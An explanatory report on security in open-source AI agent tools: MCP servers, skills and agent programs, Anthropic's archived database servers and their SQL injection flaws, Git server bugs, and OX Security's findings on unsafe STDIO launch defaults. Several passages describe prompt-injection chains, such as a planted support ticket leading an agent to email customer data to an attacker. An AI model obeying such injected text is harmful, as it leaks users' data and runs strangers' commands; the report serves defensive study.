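# Security practices in community-built open-source tools for AI agents

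## What community agent tools are and what they can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. The model itself only produces text, so it needs other programs to open a file, send an email or change a database record. Volunteers, single developers and small projects build many of these programs and publish them as open source, which lets anyone read, install, copy and change the code.

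### Four kinds of software

Many agent tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through this standard. It can run on a remote machine or on the user's own laptop. For example, the MCP documentation describes a filesystem server that runs on the user's machine and works with the files there, and a server from Sentry, an error-tracking company, that runs on Sentry's platform.

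A skill is simpler than that, consisting of a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md. Everything else in the folder, including scripts, is optional under the Agent Skills *Specification*. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical skill for code review, which instructs the agent to read every source file in a directory, run a bundled script on each and write a report. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and other developers adopted them quickly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found some form of skills support in nine.

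Plugins and wrappers mostly repackage other things. A plugin is an installable add-on for an agent and may bundle skills, MCP servers and scripts. The payments company Stripe, for instance, ships six skills in a plugin for Claude. A wrapper is a program that makes an existing model, protocol or system command usable by an agent or a person. NextChat, an open-source chat application, wraps language models and can also connect them to the MCP servers listed in its configuration file.

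A complete agent program, such as OpenClaw, is the software that runs the agent itself. OpenClaw's use spread faster than its safeguards developed. The user installs it and states a goal in ordinary language, and the program carries out the model's decisions through the command shell, files, browser and messaging accounts. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such programs with developer libraries. A developer who builds on a library decides what privileges the finished product gets, whereas OpenClaw is already a finished product and runs with all the privileges of the person who installs it.

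*@skills* (2026), which crawled 1,133 public repositories in July 2026, found that publishers include individual authors, collections that re-host other people's skills, and companies such as Amazon Web Services (138 skills) and Google (92). Most publishers are small. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 marketplace listings from 2,392 publishers, who had a median of one listing each and a maximum of 266.

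Developers distribute local MCP servers mainly through npm and PyPI, the public package collections for JavaScript and Python. Most skills sit on GitHub, the code-hosting site. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces such as Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory index skills hosted there, while ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, stores the skills itself. Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills.

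### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks an agent program to find last month's invoices in a folder and add them up. The program has already fetched a list of tools from each connected MCP server, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. It gives the model this list and the user's request. The model outputs a tool name and arguments, perhaps a file search with a folder name and a date, and the program sends the call to the right server. The server's own code does the search and returns the result, usually as text, which the program adds to the model's context. The model then calls another tool or replies to the user.

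Much of the text in this loop comes from strangers. The server's developer wrote the tool descriptions, and a tool's result may contain a web page, an email or a customer's bug report. All of it enters the same context as the user's request, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several classes of MCP flaw to agents trusting this text. When an agent takes such text as an instruction, it is called prompt injection.

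A person can approve or reject a tool call after the model chooses it and before it runs. The MCP standard leaves that step to the application. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) classified 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers and found that 37.2% stop for approval before a tool runs. NextChat, a chat application, logs the call and runs it without asking for approval. ChatMCP, another chat application, opens a dialog that the user has to answer first.

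A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses without a separate server. The agent first loads only the skill's name and description. When a task seems to match, it loads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. It does all this with the tools and access it already has.

### What comes within reach

On an ordinary personal computer, the operating system decides what a program may do largely by the user account it runs under. An AI application starts a local MCP server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, an arrangement known as STDIO launch. The server runs under the user's account, so it can open any documents, configuration files, access keys and browser data that the account can open. It also inherits environment variables, which are settings passed from one program to the next,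 and developers often store passwords for online services in them. Unless someone restricts it, even a tool that only reports the weather has all this access, though it needs none of it.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the application and the server may run with equivalent privilege and that the STDIO connection between them "is not a sandbox" (an environment that limits what a program can access). It adds that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) recommends that developers have their applications launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, but the connection does not enforce this.

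Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill adds no new privileges but lets its author direct an agent that already has many. In half of their 6,309 listings, they found evidence that the skill could run shell commands. The share was 35% for reading files, 31% each for writing files and for sending data over the network, and 13% for accessing credentials. A language model inferred most of this from the contents of each skill's folder, and the sample leaves out both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the shares are not rates for whole marketplaces. They measure what skills can do, and most skills with these abilities have a good reason for them. A skill's header can list tools, but the list only pre-approves those tools and does not limit the agent to them.

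Complete agent programs hold all of this access at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that every stage in these programs, from assembling the prompt to checking permissions, runs with the same privileges, so nothing inside the program isolates a fault in one stage from the rest.

Tools offered over the network reverse much of the picture. The program runs on its operator's machine and cannot open the user's files by itself; it receives the arguments of each call and any account access that the user grants it. What a flaw endangers first is the operator's side: the database behind the tool, the cloud account, the internal network. Strangers can also get at it more easily. Common hosting platforms give each server a public address and require no login, as Padilla notes, and login is optional in the MCP standard as well. A local server on a STDIO connection is out of reach from other machines.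 (A local server that listens for web requests instead is less safe, since a hostile web page can sometimes reach it through the user's browser.)

Running a tool on a remote server does not fully protect the user, because the server's responses still enter the model's context, and the same agent may have shell access to the user's laptop.

### Vulnerable, malicious, exposed

A vulnerable tool has an unintended flaw, such as a server that passes text from the model to the shell without checking it. A malicious tool is designed to do harm. An exposed tool can be reached by strangers, which may be intentional, as with a public documentation search. A tool can fit one or all of these descriptions, so the percentage of tools that fit one reveals little about the percentages for the others. For example, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found no sign of malicious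 behaviour among popular skills on Skills.sh, but up to 9% had weaknesses that an attacker could use, such as embedded passwords or careless handling of outside content.

Some well-known figures do not separate malicious skills from insecure ones. Liu and colleagues reported in January 2026 that 26.1% of 31,132 skills contained at least one vulnerability. Their definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate credential theft, careless code and merely risky patterns, because their detector could not reliably tell these apart. The 26.1% therefore includes skills that steal keys as well as skills that do not specify an exact version of a library they use.

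A reported finding, which a scanner or model has flagged, also differs from a confirmed vulnerability, which a person has reproduced or verified. Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace scanners marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then checked 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with its GitHub repository to see whether the surrounding project explained the flagged behaviour. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, stayed suspicious. That rate applies to flagged skills with a repository to compare, not to all skills. The check also tests only whether a skill is consistent with its project, so an attacker might pass it by building a convincing project around a malicious skill.

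Running the software gives firmer evidence. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) began with 98,380 skills, tested the behaviour of the 4,287 that already looked suspicious, and confirmed 157 as malicious. Because the other skills were not tested this way, 157 is a minimum. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

### How a flaw becomes public

Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers privately, so attackers don't learn of it before users can update. The maintainers reproduce it, write a fix and release a new version. Then they publish an advisory, a notice of what was wrong and which versions it affects, and obtain a CVE, the flaw's number in a shared international catalogue. Security teams check their installed software against that catalogue, so they can easily miss a flaw that has no number.

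The MCP project has enabled private vulnerability reporting for its specification and every official software development kit, the libraries developers use to build servers and applications. Maintainers who receive a report check whether the other kits share the flaw, so that the fixes can be released together, and GitHub assigns the CVE identifier.

A one-person project may lack any of these links. If the owner never turned on private reporting, someone who finds a flaw may only be able to report it on the public issue tracker, where attackers can read it too. The owner may also have abandoned the project. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could take over and that marketplaces still used as the source of 121 skills. An owner who fixes the flaw may not publish an advisory. Installing a skill makes a copy, so a fix to the original may not reach people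 who have already installed the skill.

Public vulnerability records are therefore late and uneven. Padilla tested 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. An embargo gives maintainers 90 days before publication, and at the time of writing 19 of the 68 were public. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published advisories about OpenClaw's source code. Such a large number reflects scrutiny and record-keeping as well as bad code, and a neglected project with the same flaws could have no advisories. Maintainers also decide what counts as a vulnerability. The MCP policy treats a local server's ability to run code on the user's machine as intended behavior, so it gets no advisory.

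### How many tools there are

Published totals for MCP servers in 2026 range from about 20,000 to more than 300,000, mainly because researchers count different things. The official registry is the narrowest source. It is a catalogue of server descriptions backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still labels it a preview. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) downloaded all of it. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) searched five directories, six package registries and public code. It calls the results candidates because some are not MCP servers, and nobody has measured how many. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) went furthest by also trying the usual MCP addresses on hostnames containing "mcp" in public logs of web certificates. For skills, *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues,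 2026) searched GitHub repositories with more than three stars and more than three recent updates.

| Date | What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Skills on two marketplaces, before filtering | 42,447 | Liu and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Distinct skills on three marketplaces and GitHub | 238,180 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Candidate skill files on GitHub | 296,051 | Huang and colleagues |
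| June 2026 | Candidate MCP server projects | 78,302 | Tounoussi and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Servers in the official MCP Registry | 21,643 | *Same Name, Different Server* |
| November 2026 | Network addresses of possible MCP servers | 332,130 | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Addresses that listed their tools without a login | 101,363 | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Local MCP packages with a readable release | 122,656 | Pouryousef and colleagues |

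One operator can run many addresses, so a count of addresses can overstate the number of projects. Directory totals also differ. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recorded 61,213 listings on Glama and 17,858 on MCP.so. None of these totals measure use. In July, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for their main development kits, but automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly.

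The number of skills has clearly grown, but the table makes the growth rate look more precise than it is. The March count covers more sources than the December count, and it excludes exact duplicates but includes copies with a single changed line. Counts from a single marketplace are easier to compare. Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of skillsmp.com, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 in January 2026. Part of that increase may come from better crawling, because the December team had to assemble the catalogue through the site's search function.

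## Anthropic's example database servers, copied after they were retired

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with a collection of small reference implementations, which are example servers that show developers how the standard works and are not intended for production use. The collection sat in one GitHub repository and held about twenty servers, including ones for Slack, Google Drive, the version-control program Git and two databases, SQLite and PostgreSQL (Postgres). On 29 May 2025 Anthropic moved most of them to a second repository and archived that second repository, which means anyone can still read and copy it but nobody can change it. The collection's README file lists seven current servers and thirteen archived ones, including both database servers.

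### The SQLite flaw

Programs give a database its instructions in a language called SQL. If a program pastes outside text into an SQL instruction, the database may run part of that text as an instruction. Programmers have known about this flaw, called SQL injection, for decades. The standard fix is to send the instruction and the outside text separately, so the database cannot confuse them. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, Anthropic's SQLite server did not do this.

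Trend Micro, a security company, reported the flaw privately on 11 June 2025, thirteen days after the repository was archived. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the repository was an archived demo. With no official patch planned, Trend Micro published a fix that people could apply by hand to their own copies.

An outside developer had already proposed on GitHub that the same server's write tool accept only certain kinds of instruction, a narrower change than Trend Micro's. A maintainer labelled the problem a bug in April 2025. After the server was archived, the maintainers declined the proposal, saying they wanted to reduce maintenance work and concentrate on a smaller set of servers.

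In an ordinary application, SQL injection lets an attacker read or alter records. When an agent reads the database, an altered record can also change what the agent does next. Trend Micro illustrates this with a company whose agent sorts customer support tickets. Customers submit tickets through a web form, and the flaw lets an attacker plant an extra record that already has the status "open". The agent reads this record as an ordinary ticket. If it follows the instructions in the text, it can use its other tools, such as email, to send customer data to the attacker, who never had access to the email system.

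Trend Micro built this example and does not report a real attack. The attack works only if the model follows the planted text and the email tool runs without approval. An attacker could try the same thing without SQL injection by writing hostile instructions in a normal ticket. The flaw makes the attack easier because the planted record bypasses any checks the company applies to incoming tickets.

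### What 5,000 forks can and cannot show

Trend Micro writes that people had forked or copied the SQLite server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and concludes that the flawed code is now in thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. The fork count cannot support that conclusion, because a fork copies a whole repository to another GitHub account, and the SQLite server shared its repository with all the other example servers. Someone who wanted only the Slack server also got the SQLite one.

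The number of forks of the collection kept rising after the SQLite server was moved out of it. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers* recorded 660 forks in December 2024, and legost.in's *MCP Servers* recorded 10,968 in June 2026. Forks made after the move do not include the SQLite server in their current files.

Developers fork a repository to propose a change, keep a copy or build on the code, and many forks never run. The fork count also excludes use by companies that install the server as a package or paste its code into a private project. The number of live SQLite servers could therefore be far below 5,000 or, in principle, above it.

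Anthropic cannot change other people's forks, so each fork's owner has to bring in later changes, and some never do. In August 2026, one fork of the Model Context Protocol collection still had the README from before the archiving, which presents retired servers as current. Other owners have made their own repairs. In September 2025, the developer of *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* released a version that handles outside text separately, and added tests for SQL injection because of news reports about the original. Nobody appears to have counted how many copies have been repaired.

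### The Postgres package

The evidence of continued use is much better for the Postgres server, because people install it as a package from npm, which counts downloads. The server lets an agent read a Postgres database without changing it. A company could use it to let an agent answer questions about sales records.

This server is meant to run whatever query the model writes, so it could not rely on the standard remedy for SQL injection. Instead, it put the database into a read-only mode before each query, in which Postgres refuses any change. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several instructions in one request, so a request could end the read-only mode partway through and then alter or delete data.

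Datadog's patch allows one instruction per request and discards the database connection afterwards. Users can also protect themselves by giving the server a read-only database account, which Datadog recommends in any case. Without the patch, a smaller problem remains, because successive requests share a connection and one user could change its settings so that the next user's queries fail.

Anthropic published the server on 19 November 2024. Eight days later, a security researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports. Datadog found the flaw independently and sent Anthropic a report and a finished patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April, Datadog sent the patch to Zed Industries, the maker of a code editor, which had its own fork of the server. Zed released a fixed version that day.

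Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived it the same day, but did not release the corrected version on npm or Docker Hub, another site people install software from. Anyone who installs the official package therefore still gets the flawed version, 0.6.2. A developer who signs as wei noted on 30 May 2026 that the package had gone 541 days without a release. It also had no link to its source code, so security scanners cannot compare the two.

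When Datadog published its findings in August 2025, npm was recording about 21,000 downloads a week, and usage has grown since. The monthly figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* and Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*.

| Month | Downloads from npm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 81,935 | Ecosyste.ms |
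| About August 2025 | 89,487 | Ecosyste.ms |
| November 2025 | 100,059 | Pauly |
| Spring 2026 | 301,440 | Pauly |
| The month after | 312,391 | Pauly |

Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* gives a similar figure, 61,057 downloads a week in late April 2026. Yaw Labs' *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp*, the description of a competing server last updated in August 2026, gives a much lower one, about 20,000 a week. That number matches Datadog's from a year earlier and may be repeated from it.

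Downloads indicate use better than forks do, but they do not measure the number of users or production databases. Pauly, who sells a competing product, attributes the downloads to a mix of demonstrations, automated test runs, new projects and some teams that have connected the server to real data. Any of these could explain the threefold rise since November.

According to Pauly, people keep installing the retired package because it has an official name, comes first in web searches and appears in older tutorials, while the explicit warning is in a GitHub repository they may never visit. Pauly also writes that the npm page does not call the package archived, but both Datadog and Ecosyste.ms list it as deprecated, a label that makes npm print a warning during installation. An AI application that starts the server in the background may not show that warning to anyone.

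Users who do see the warning have to choose a replacement themselves. Glama's *20 Best PostgreSQL MCP Servers, Compared (September 2026)* (2026) draws on 1,109 Postgres servers in its registry. A wrong choice can be worse than the old package. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a malicious npm package with nearly the same name as the official one, which sends out the computer's name as soon as someone installs it.

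### The Git server, which Anthropic kept and fixed

Anthropic kept its Git server, mcp-server-git, in the maintained collection. Pauly suggests that Anthropic kept the servers with little security risk and retired those that hold credentials for other systems, but the Git server does not fit that pattern well. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three vulnerabilities in that server, each with its own CVE.

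Users can configure the server to work on a single repository, but the server did not check that requests stayed inside it. One of its tools could create a repository in any folder, and another passed text from the model to the Git program unchecked. An attacker could use prompt injection, for example in a bug report that the agent reads, to delete files or bring private ones into the model's context. The security company Cyata found that this worked with the default settings. An attacker could also run their own code if the agent had a second tool that could write files, as many programming assistants do.

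Anthropic was slow to accept the problem. Cyata first reported it on 24 June 2025. A day later the report was marked "informative", a status for reports that need no fix. Cyata sent stronger evidence in July, and Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted the report on 10 September. GitLab lists one of the three flaws as fixed in a September version. The other two were fixed in December, almost six months after the first report.

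Published ratings of the three flaws range from medium to critical. SOCRadar, a security company, scores them between 6.3 and 6.5 out of 10 (medium). GitLab's database scores two of them at 8.8 and 8.1 (high). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) labels all three critical. Its dataset holds 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities disclosed up to February 2026, so this one example server accounts for an eighth of them.

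Anthropic handled a fourth flaw more smoothly. GitLab notes that the outside researcher who reported it also wrote the fix, which Anthropic released in *mcp-server-git 2026.1.14* (2026) on 14 January 2026. The public record, NVD's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), followed six weeks later, after users had had time to update. Datadog had also given Anthropic a finished patch for the Postgres server, but users of the official package never received it. Neither Datadog nor Trend Micro mentions a CVE for the database flaws, and flaws without one are easier to overlook.

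### Who is responsible for example code

Anthropic has a reasonable case for leaving the archived servers alone. Trend Micro itself says the SQLite code was clearly advertised as a reference implementation. The notice on the archive, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, offers no security guarantees and no further fixes. The code also looks like a demonstration. Pauly describes the Postgres server as 130 lines with no time limit on queries and no way to hide sensitive columns, and agrees that Anthropic was right not to treat it as a production tool. Maintaining connections to a dozen outside products is a lot of work for the publisher of a standard, and those products' owners are often better placed to do it. GitHub (2025), for instance, worked with Anthropic to rewrite the GitHub server and now publishes it. The README also lists successors for the Brave Search and Slack servers,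 but none for SQLite or Postgres.

Critics reply that developers treat a leading laboratory's example as a model to copy, whatever its label. SOCRadar writes that many programming tools use Anthropic's Git server as a blueprint, but gives no count. Some guides omit the label. AgentWiki's *MCP Servers* calls the collection "production-ready", and mygithub05253's *modelcontextprotocol/servers*, a study guide, recommends it as trustworthy because Anthropic maintains it. These two small websites provide little evidence of how most developers behave.

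Anthropic's own documentation is better evidence for the critics. The archive's notice refers people who need a server for production use to the maintained collection, but the README there warns that its servers are not production-ready either, and the collection no longer includes a database server. In April 2026 the same README still included a sample configuration that starts four servers, two of which, GitHub and Postgres, are retired. The warning may also have been added late, since the opening of the old README in the fork calls the servers reference implementations but lacks the warning about production use that now follows.

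Anthropic's argument is stronger for the forks than for the Postgres package. Someone who forks example code takes over its upkeep, and a patch in the archive would not have reached existing forks automatically. But the npm package still comes from the official MCP account, and Anthropic had already corrected the source. One more release would have protected everyone who installs the package without specifying a version, which is how the sample configuration installs it. A new release might have suggested that maintenance would continue, but Anthropic could have marked that version as deprecated too.

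Since then, the project has also withdrawn security support from the example servers it still maintains. In November 2025, researchers could report vulnerabilities through HackerOne under the collection's Model Context Protocol security policy. By February 2026, a Model Context Protocol notice excluded the example servers from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for such reports. A version from later that month says the repository is "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". All four fixes to the Git server came before the February changes, and the policy now gives no private way to report further flaws.

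## Unsafe defaults in the official MCP kits and the wrappers built on them

A software development kit (SDK) spreads code less visibly than an example server, whose code developers can see when they fork it. The kit handles the routine work of implementing a standard, such as opening connections, formatting messages and starting servers, so that developers do not have to write code for it. A developer lists the kit as a dependency, a package manager downloads it, and its code runs inside the developer's program. If the developer does not set an option, the program uses the kit's default.

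Projects can also use the kits indirectly, through other people's wrappers. Cantina, a security company, describes one example. The official Python kit for MCP has a function that starts a local server. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, publishes an adapter that passes a server's settings to the kit. An application that uses the adapter inherits the kit's behaviour, even if its author has never read the kit's documentation.

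### How a setting starts a program

To use a local MCP server, an application needs settings that name a program, its arguments and sometimes environment variables. The kit passes these to the operating system, which starts the program with the application's own privileges. The code that Cantina reproduces from the Python and TypeScript kits does not limit which program the settings may name. The kit also does not check that the program is an MCP server before starting it. *Ox Security Report*, a flyingpenguin blog post by the developer of a competing tool, points out that if the program is not an MCP server, the first MCP messages fail only after it has already run.

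This matters little when the person who writes the settings owns the computer, because they can already run any program on it. But a company might install an agent platform on a shared server, with a web page where staff can add MCP servers. Anyone who fills in that page, including a stranger if it needs no login, chooses a program that will run on the company's machine, which also holds its database passwords and its keys for paid models.

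According to Cantina, the danger arises only when software launches servers from settings, untrusted text can reach those settings, and the launched program has enough privileges to do harm. The kit creates the first condition, and the wrapper usually creates the second.

### What OX Security reported

OX Security, a software security company, published its findings on this behaviour on 15 April 2026. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behaviour an "architectural design decision" rather than an ordinary coding error, and attributes it to the official kits in every supported language. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX first found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let people configure their own STDIO server. OX later ran commands on six live commercial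 services and made more than 30 disclosures to projects and companies.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the affected products by how an outsider reaches the settings. In the simplest cases, strangers could use the settings page. LangFlow, a visual tool for building agents, let visitors add a server without an account. Flowise and Upsonic, two other agent-building tools, accepted only certain approved programs, but OX found that some of these could start other programs. DocsGPT and Letta showed only remote servers on their web pages, but the software behind them still accepted STDIO settings. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text on a web page could lead the agent to add a server to its own settings file, and the editor then started that server without asking the user.

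OX's main page also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but the advisory is narrower. According to the advisory, the other editors and coding assistants require at least one approval before the agent changes the file, so their makers do not count the behaviour as a vulnerability, and only Windsurf received a CVE. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it does. That is a fair criticism of approval dialogs, but they still give users a chance to reject the change.

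### Downloads, projects, reachable servers and estimated instances

OX's announcement gives four totals, which news coverage has often conflated. The largest, more than 150 million downloads, combines several packages. In flyingpenguin's breakdown, the Python kit accounts for 73 million, LiteLLM (a gateway that connects applications to many companies' models) for 57 million, and FastMCP (a framework for MCP software) for 22 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the kit, so installing either one can add two downloads to the total. The total also includes the usual repeat downloads by automated systems.

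The second total is more than 200 open-source projects. flyingpenguin also mentions over 32,000 code repositories that depend on the affected packages, but a dependency alone does not make a project vulnerable. For example, a program that only starts one server chosen by its developer contains the same launch function but gives outsiders no way to use it.

OX reports more than 7,000 reachable servers. flyingpenguin gives the exact number as 7,374, including 915 for LangFlow, and says it comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The flyingpenguin post describes all 7,374 as confirmed vulnerable and says OX took over thousands of servers. But OX's own page calls the servers publicly accessible and reports running commands on six live platforms.

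The last total, "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", is an estimated upper limit, about 27 times the number of servers on Shodan. OX Security does not use it consistently. Its *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* instead reports more than 200,000 "exposed servers", and gives 50 million downloads under a headline of 150 million. The six platforms and the individual CVEs are stronger evidence than any of the four totals.

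### Which products received a fix

OX's main page lists ten CVEs. Three are marked as patched (LiteLLM, DocsGPT and the agent platform Bisheng), and one, Upsonic, is marked with a warning. The other six, including Windsurf, have the status "Reported", with no fix listed. SecurityWeek wrote that the disclosures had led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's table marks only three as patched. The longer advisory adds Flowise and the chatbot platform LangBot, which brings OX's numbered findings to twelve.

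In LiteLLM, a user with permission to add MCP servers could run commands on the gateway's machine. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), the company's chief executive and technology chief, stress in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. Their fix allows the gateway to launch only programs on a list of known ones, and repeats the check at launch so that settings saved before the update cannot bypass it. It also allows only administrators to use the functions for testing a new server.

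Other researchers had already found the same weakness in LibreChat, an open-source chat application. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22252* (2026), any logged-in user could run commands with full administrator rights inside the application's container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.

Sources conflict on which versions of Flowise are affected. *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, a page on the small website Patch Day Alert, gives 3.1.0 as the fixed version. OX's advisory lists versions above 3.1.0 as affected, probably because someone reversed the inequality sign. An OX researcher told Assured (2026) in May that Windsurf's security team had not answered the disclosure and that the flaw remained unpatched.

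| Product and CVE | What was exposed | Fix | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreChat, CVE-2026-22252 | Any logged-in user could run commands in the container | v0.8.2-rc2 | By January 2026 | MITRE |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-30623 | Users allowed to add servers could run commands on the gateway | 1.83.7 (first stable version) | By April 2026 | Dholakia and Jaffer |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-40933 | Users who could add a server could run commands despite a filter | 3.1.0, on weak evidence | 2026 | Patch Day Alert |
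| Windsurf, CVE-2026-30615 | Hostile web content could start programs on the user's computer | None | Still unpatched in May 2026 | Assured |

Attackers have since used this weakness in LiteLLM. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), a record from 8 May, covers the two functions that let a user try out an MCP server before saving it. Dholakia and Jaffer had already named both functions in their April notice, and the same release fixed them. On 8 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). A fixed version had been available for at least a month. Requiring a key did not prevent the attacks. A gateway gives many people and programs access to models, so a valid key is a lower barrier there than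 in a private tool.

The official record of the first LiteLLM flaw came late and is hard to use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of 15 July, three months after OX's announcement. It lists only version 1.18.10, far older than the versions OSV lists for the related flaw, so a security team relying on it could easily conclude that a newer installation was safe. Its severity score of 9.8 out of 10 normally indicates that an attacker needs no login, but LiteLLM and OX agree that this flaw requires one.

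### Whether the kits are at fault

OX wrote to Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that launching programs is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro reports that Anthropic also said the user approves the change to the settings file and the project's policy leaves it to developers to check what goes into the settings. Under Model Context Protocol's published policy, the kit "does not defend either peer against a malicious counterpart". The peers are the application and the server it starts. In meeting notes from 31 March, quoted by Cantina, the maintainers wrote "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

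OX lists thirteen projects and products whose maintainers also rejected its reports, including LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon's AWS Labs and NVIDIA's agent toolkit. LangChain replied that application authors must check untrusted input. Some maintainers said their software runs the programs it launches in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker can still use the machine, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

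BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* identifies flexibility as the core of the defence. A universal standard should not dictate which programs developers may run, and a local server can be any program, including a newly written one. There is also a technical reason to put the check in the application. The kit receives the text of a command with no record of its origin, so it cannot distinguish a command typed by a stranger into a web form from one written by the developer. Only the application's author knows who can edit the settings and what else those people are allowed to do.

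This is a good argument that the kit has no bug in the usual sense, but it does not establish that the default is secure. The launch is safe only if the settings are trustworthy, and nothing in the launch code checks that or asks the developer to confirm it. As Cantina explains, the MCP project's own rules require applications that offer one-click setup of a local server to show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. Each application has to build that step itself. The policy's published summary on STDIO also deals with a different threat, in which a malicious server attacks the application that started it, or the reverse. In most of OX's cases, a third party decides which program starts.

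OX bases its case on how often developers get this wrong. It told SecurityWeek that leaving the whole burden to them is "a structural failure that guarantees vulnerability at scale". BD TechTalks adds that many people who build chat applications and internal tools are not security engineers. The reported vulnerabilities partly support this argument. Besides OX's twelve CVEs, the advisory lists five that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, and attributes them to the same cause. One of those five does not really fit, as the starter template below shows, but the same mistake appearing independently in this many products suggests that the kit makes it easy to make.

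The remedies OX proposed are less convincing than its diagnosis. flyingpenguin lists four, including identity checks for marketplace publishers, which would not change the kits. Another is to build a list of permitted programs into the kits, but Flowise already had such a list and OX got around it. That is evidence against OX's own proposal, though flyingpenguin takes it as proof that filtering by developers cannot work. To be more effective, the kits would have to restrict what the permitted programs can do as well as which programs can run, and that would block more legitimate servers.

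OX also asked for manifest-only execution, in which the kit would start only servers declared in advance in a file called a manifest. Users could then no longer run an arbitrary program by naming it in a web form. This would work only if outsiders could not supply their own manifests, and developers would have to write one for every private server. Cantina recommends a similar approach that needs no change to the kits. The application keeps a catalogue of approved servers and looks up the command for the one the user picks.

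The remaining proposal is a "dangerous mode" that a developer must switch on before the kit accepts a command with variable parts. Since the kit cannot tell a variable command from a fixed one, the switch would have to apply to every STDIO launch. Some developers would turn it on and forget about it, but every developer would see the warning while writing the code. The switch would forbid nothing, so the flexibility argument has little force against it, and Anthropic had less reason to refuse it than any of the other requests.

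OX overstates how fast a fix in the kits would work when it claims that one would have "instantly protected" millions of users. A new version of a kit protects a project's users only after the maintainers adopt it and the users update. The attacks on LiteLLM, for example, came after a fix was available.

Anthropic is also no longer the sole owner of MCP. In December 2025, a month before OX's letter, it donated the standard to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to Tom's Hardware. Changes to the kits are now formally up to a shared project, although Anthropic answered OX in its own name.

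Since then the project has mostly changed its documentation. flyingpenguin reports that after OX's first letter, the project added a recommendation to its security policy to use STDIO adapters "with caution". Developers who look in the Python kit may not see this advice, because a mirrored copy of the kit's security file contains only instructions for reporting vulnerabilities.

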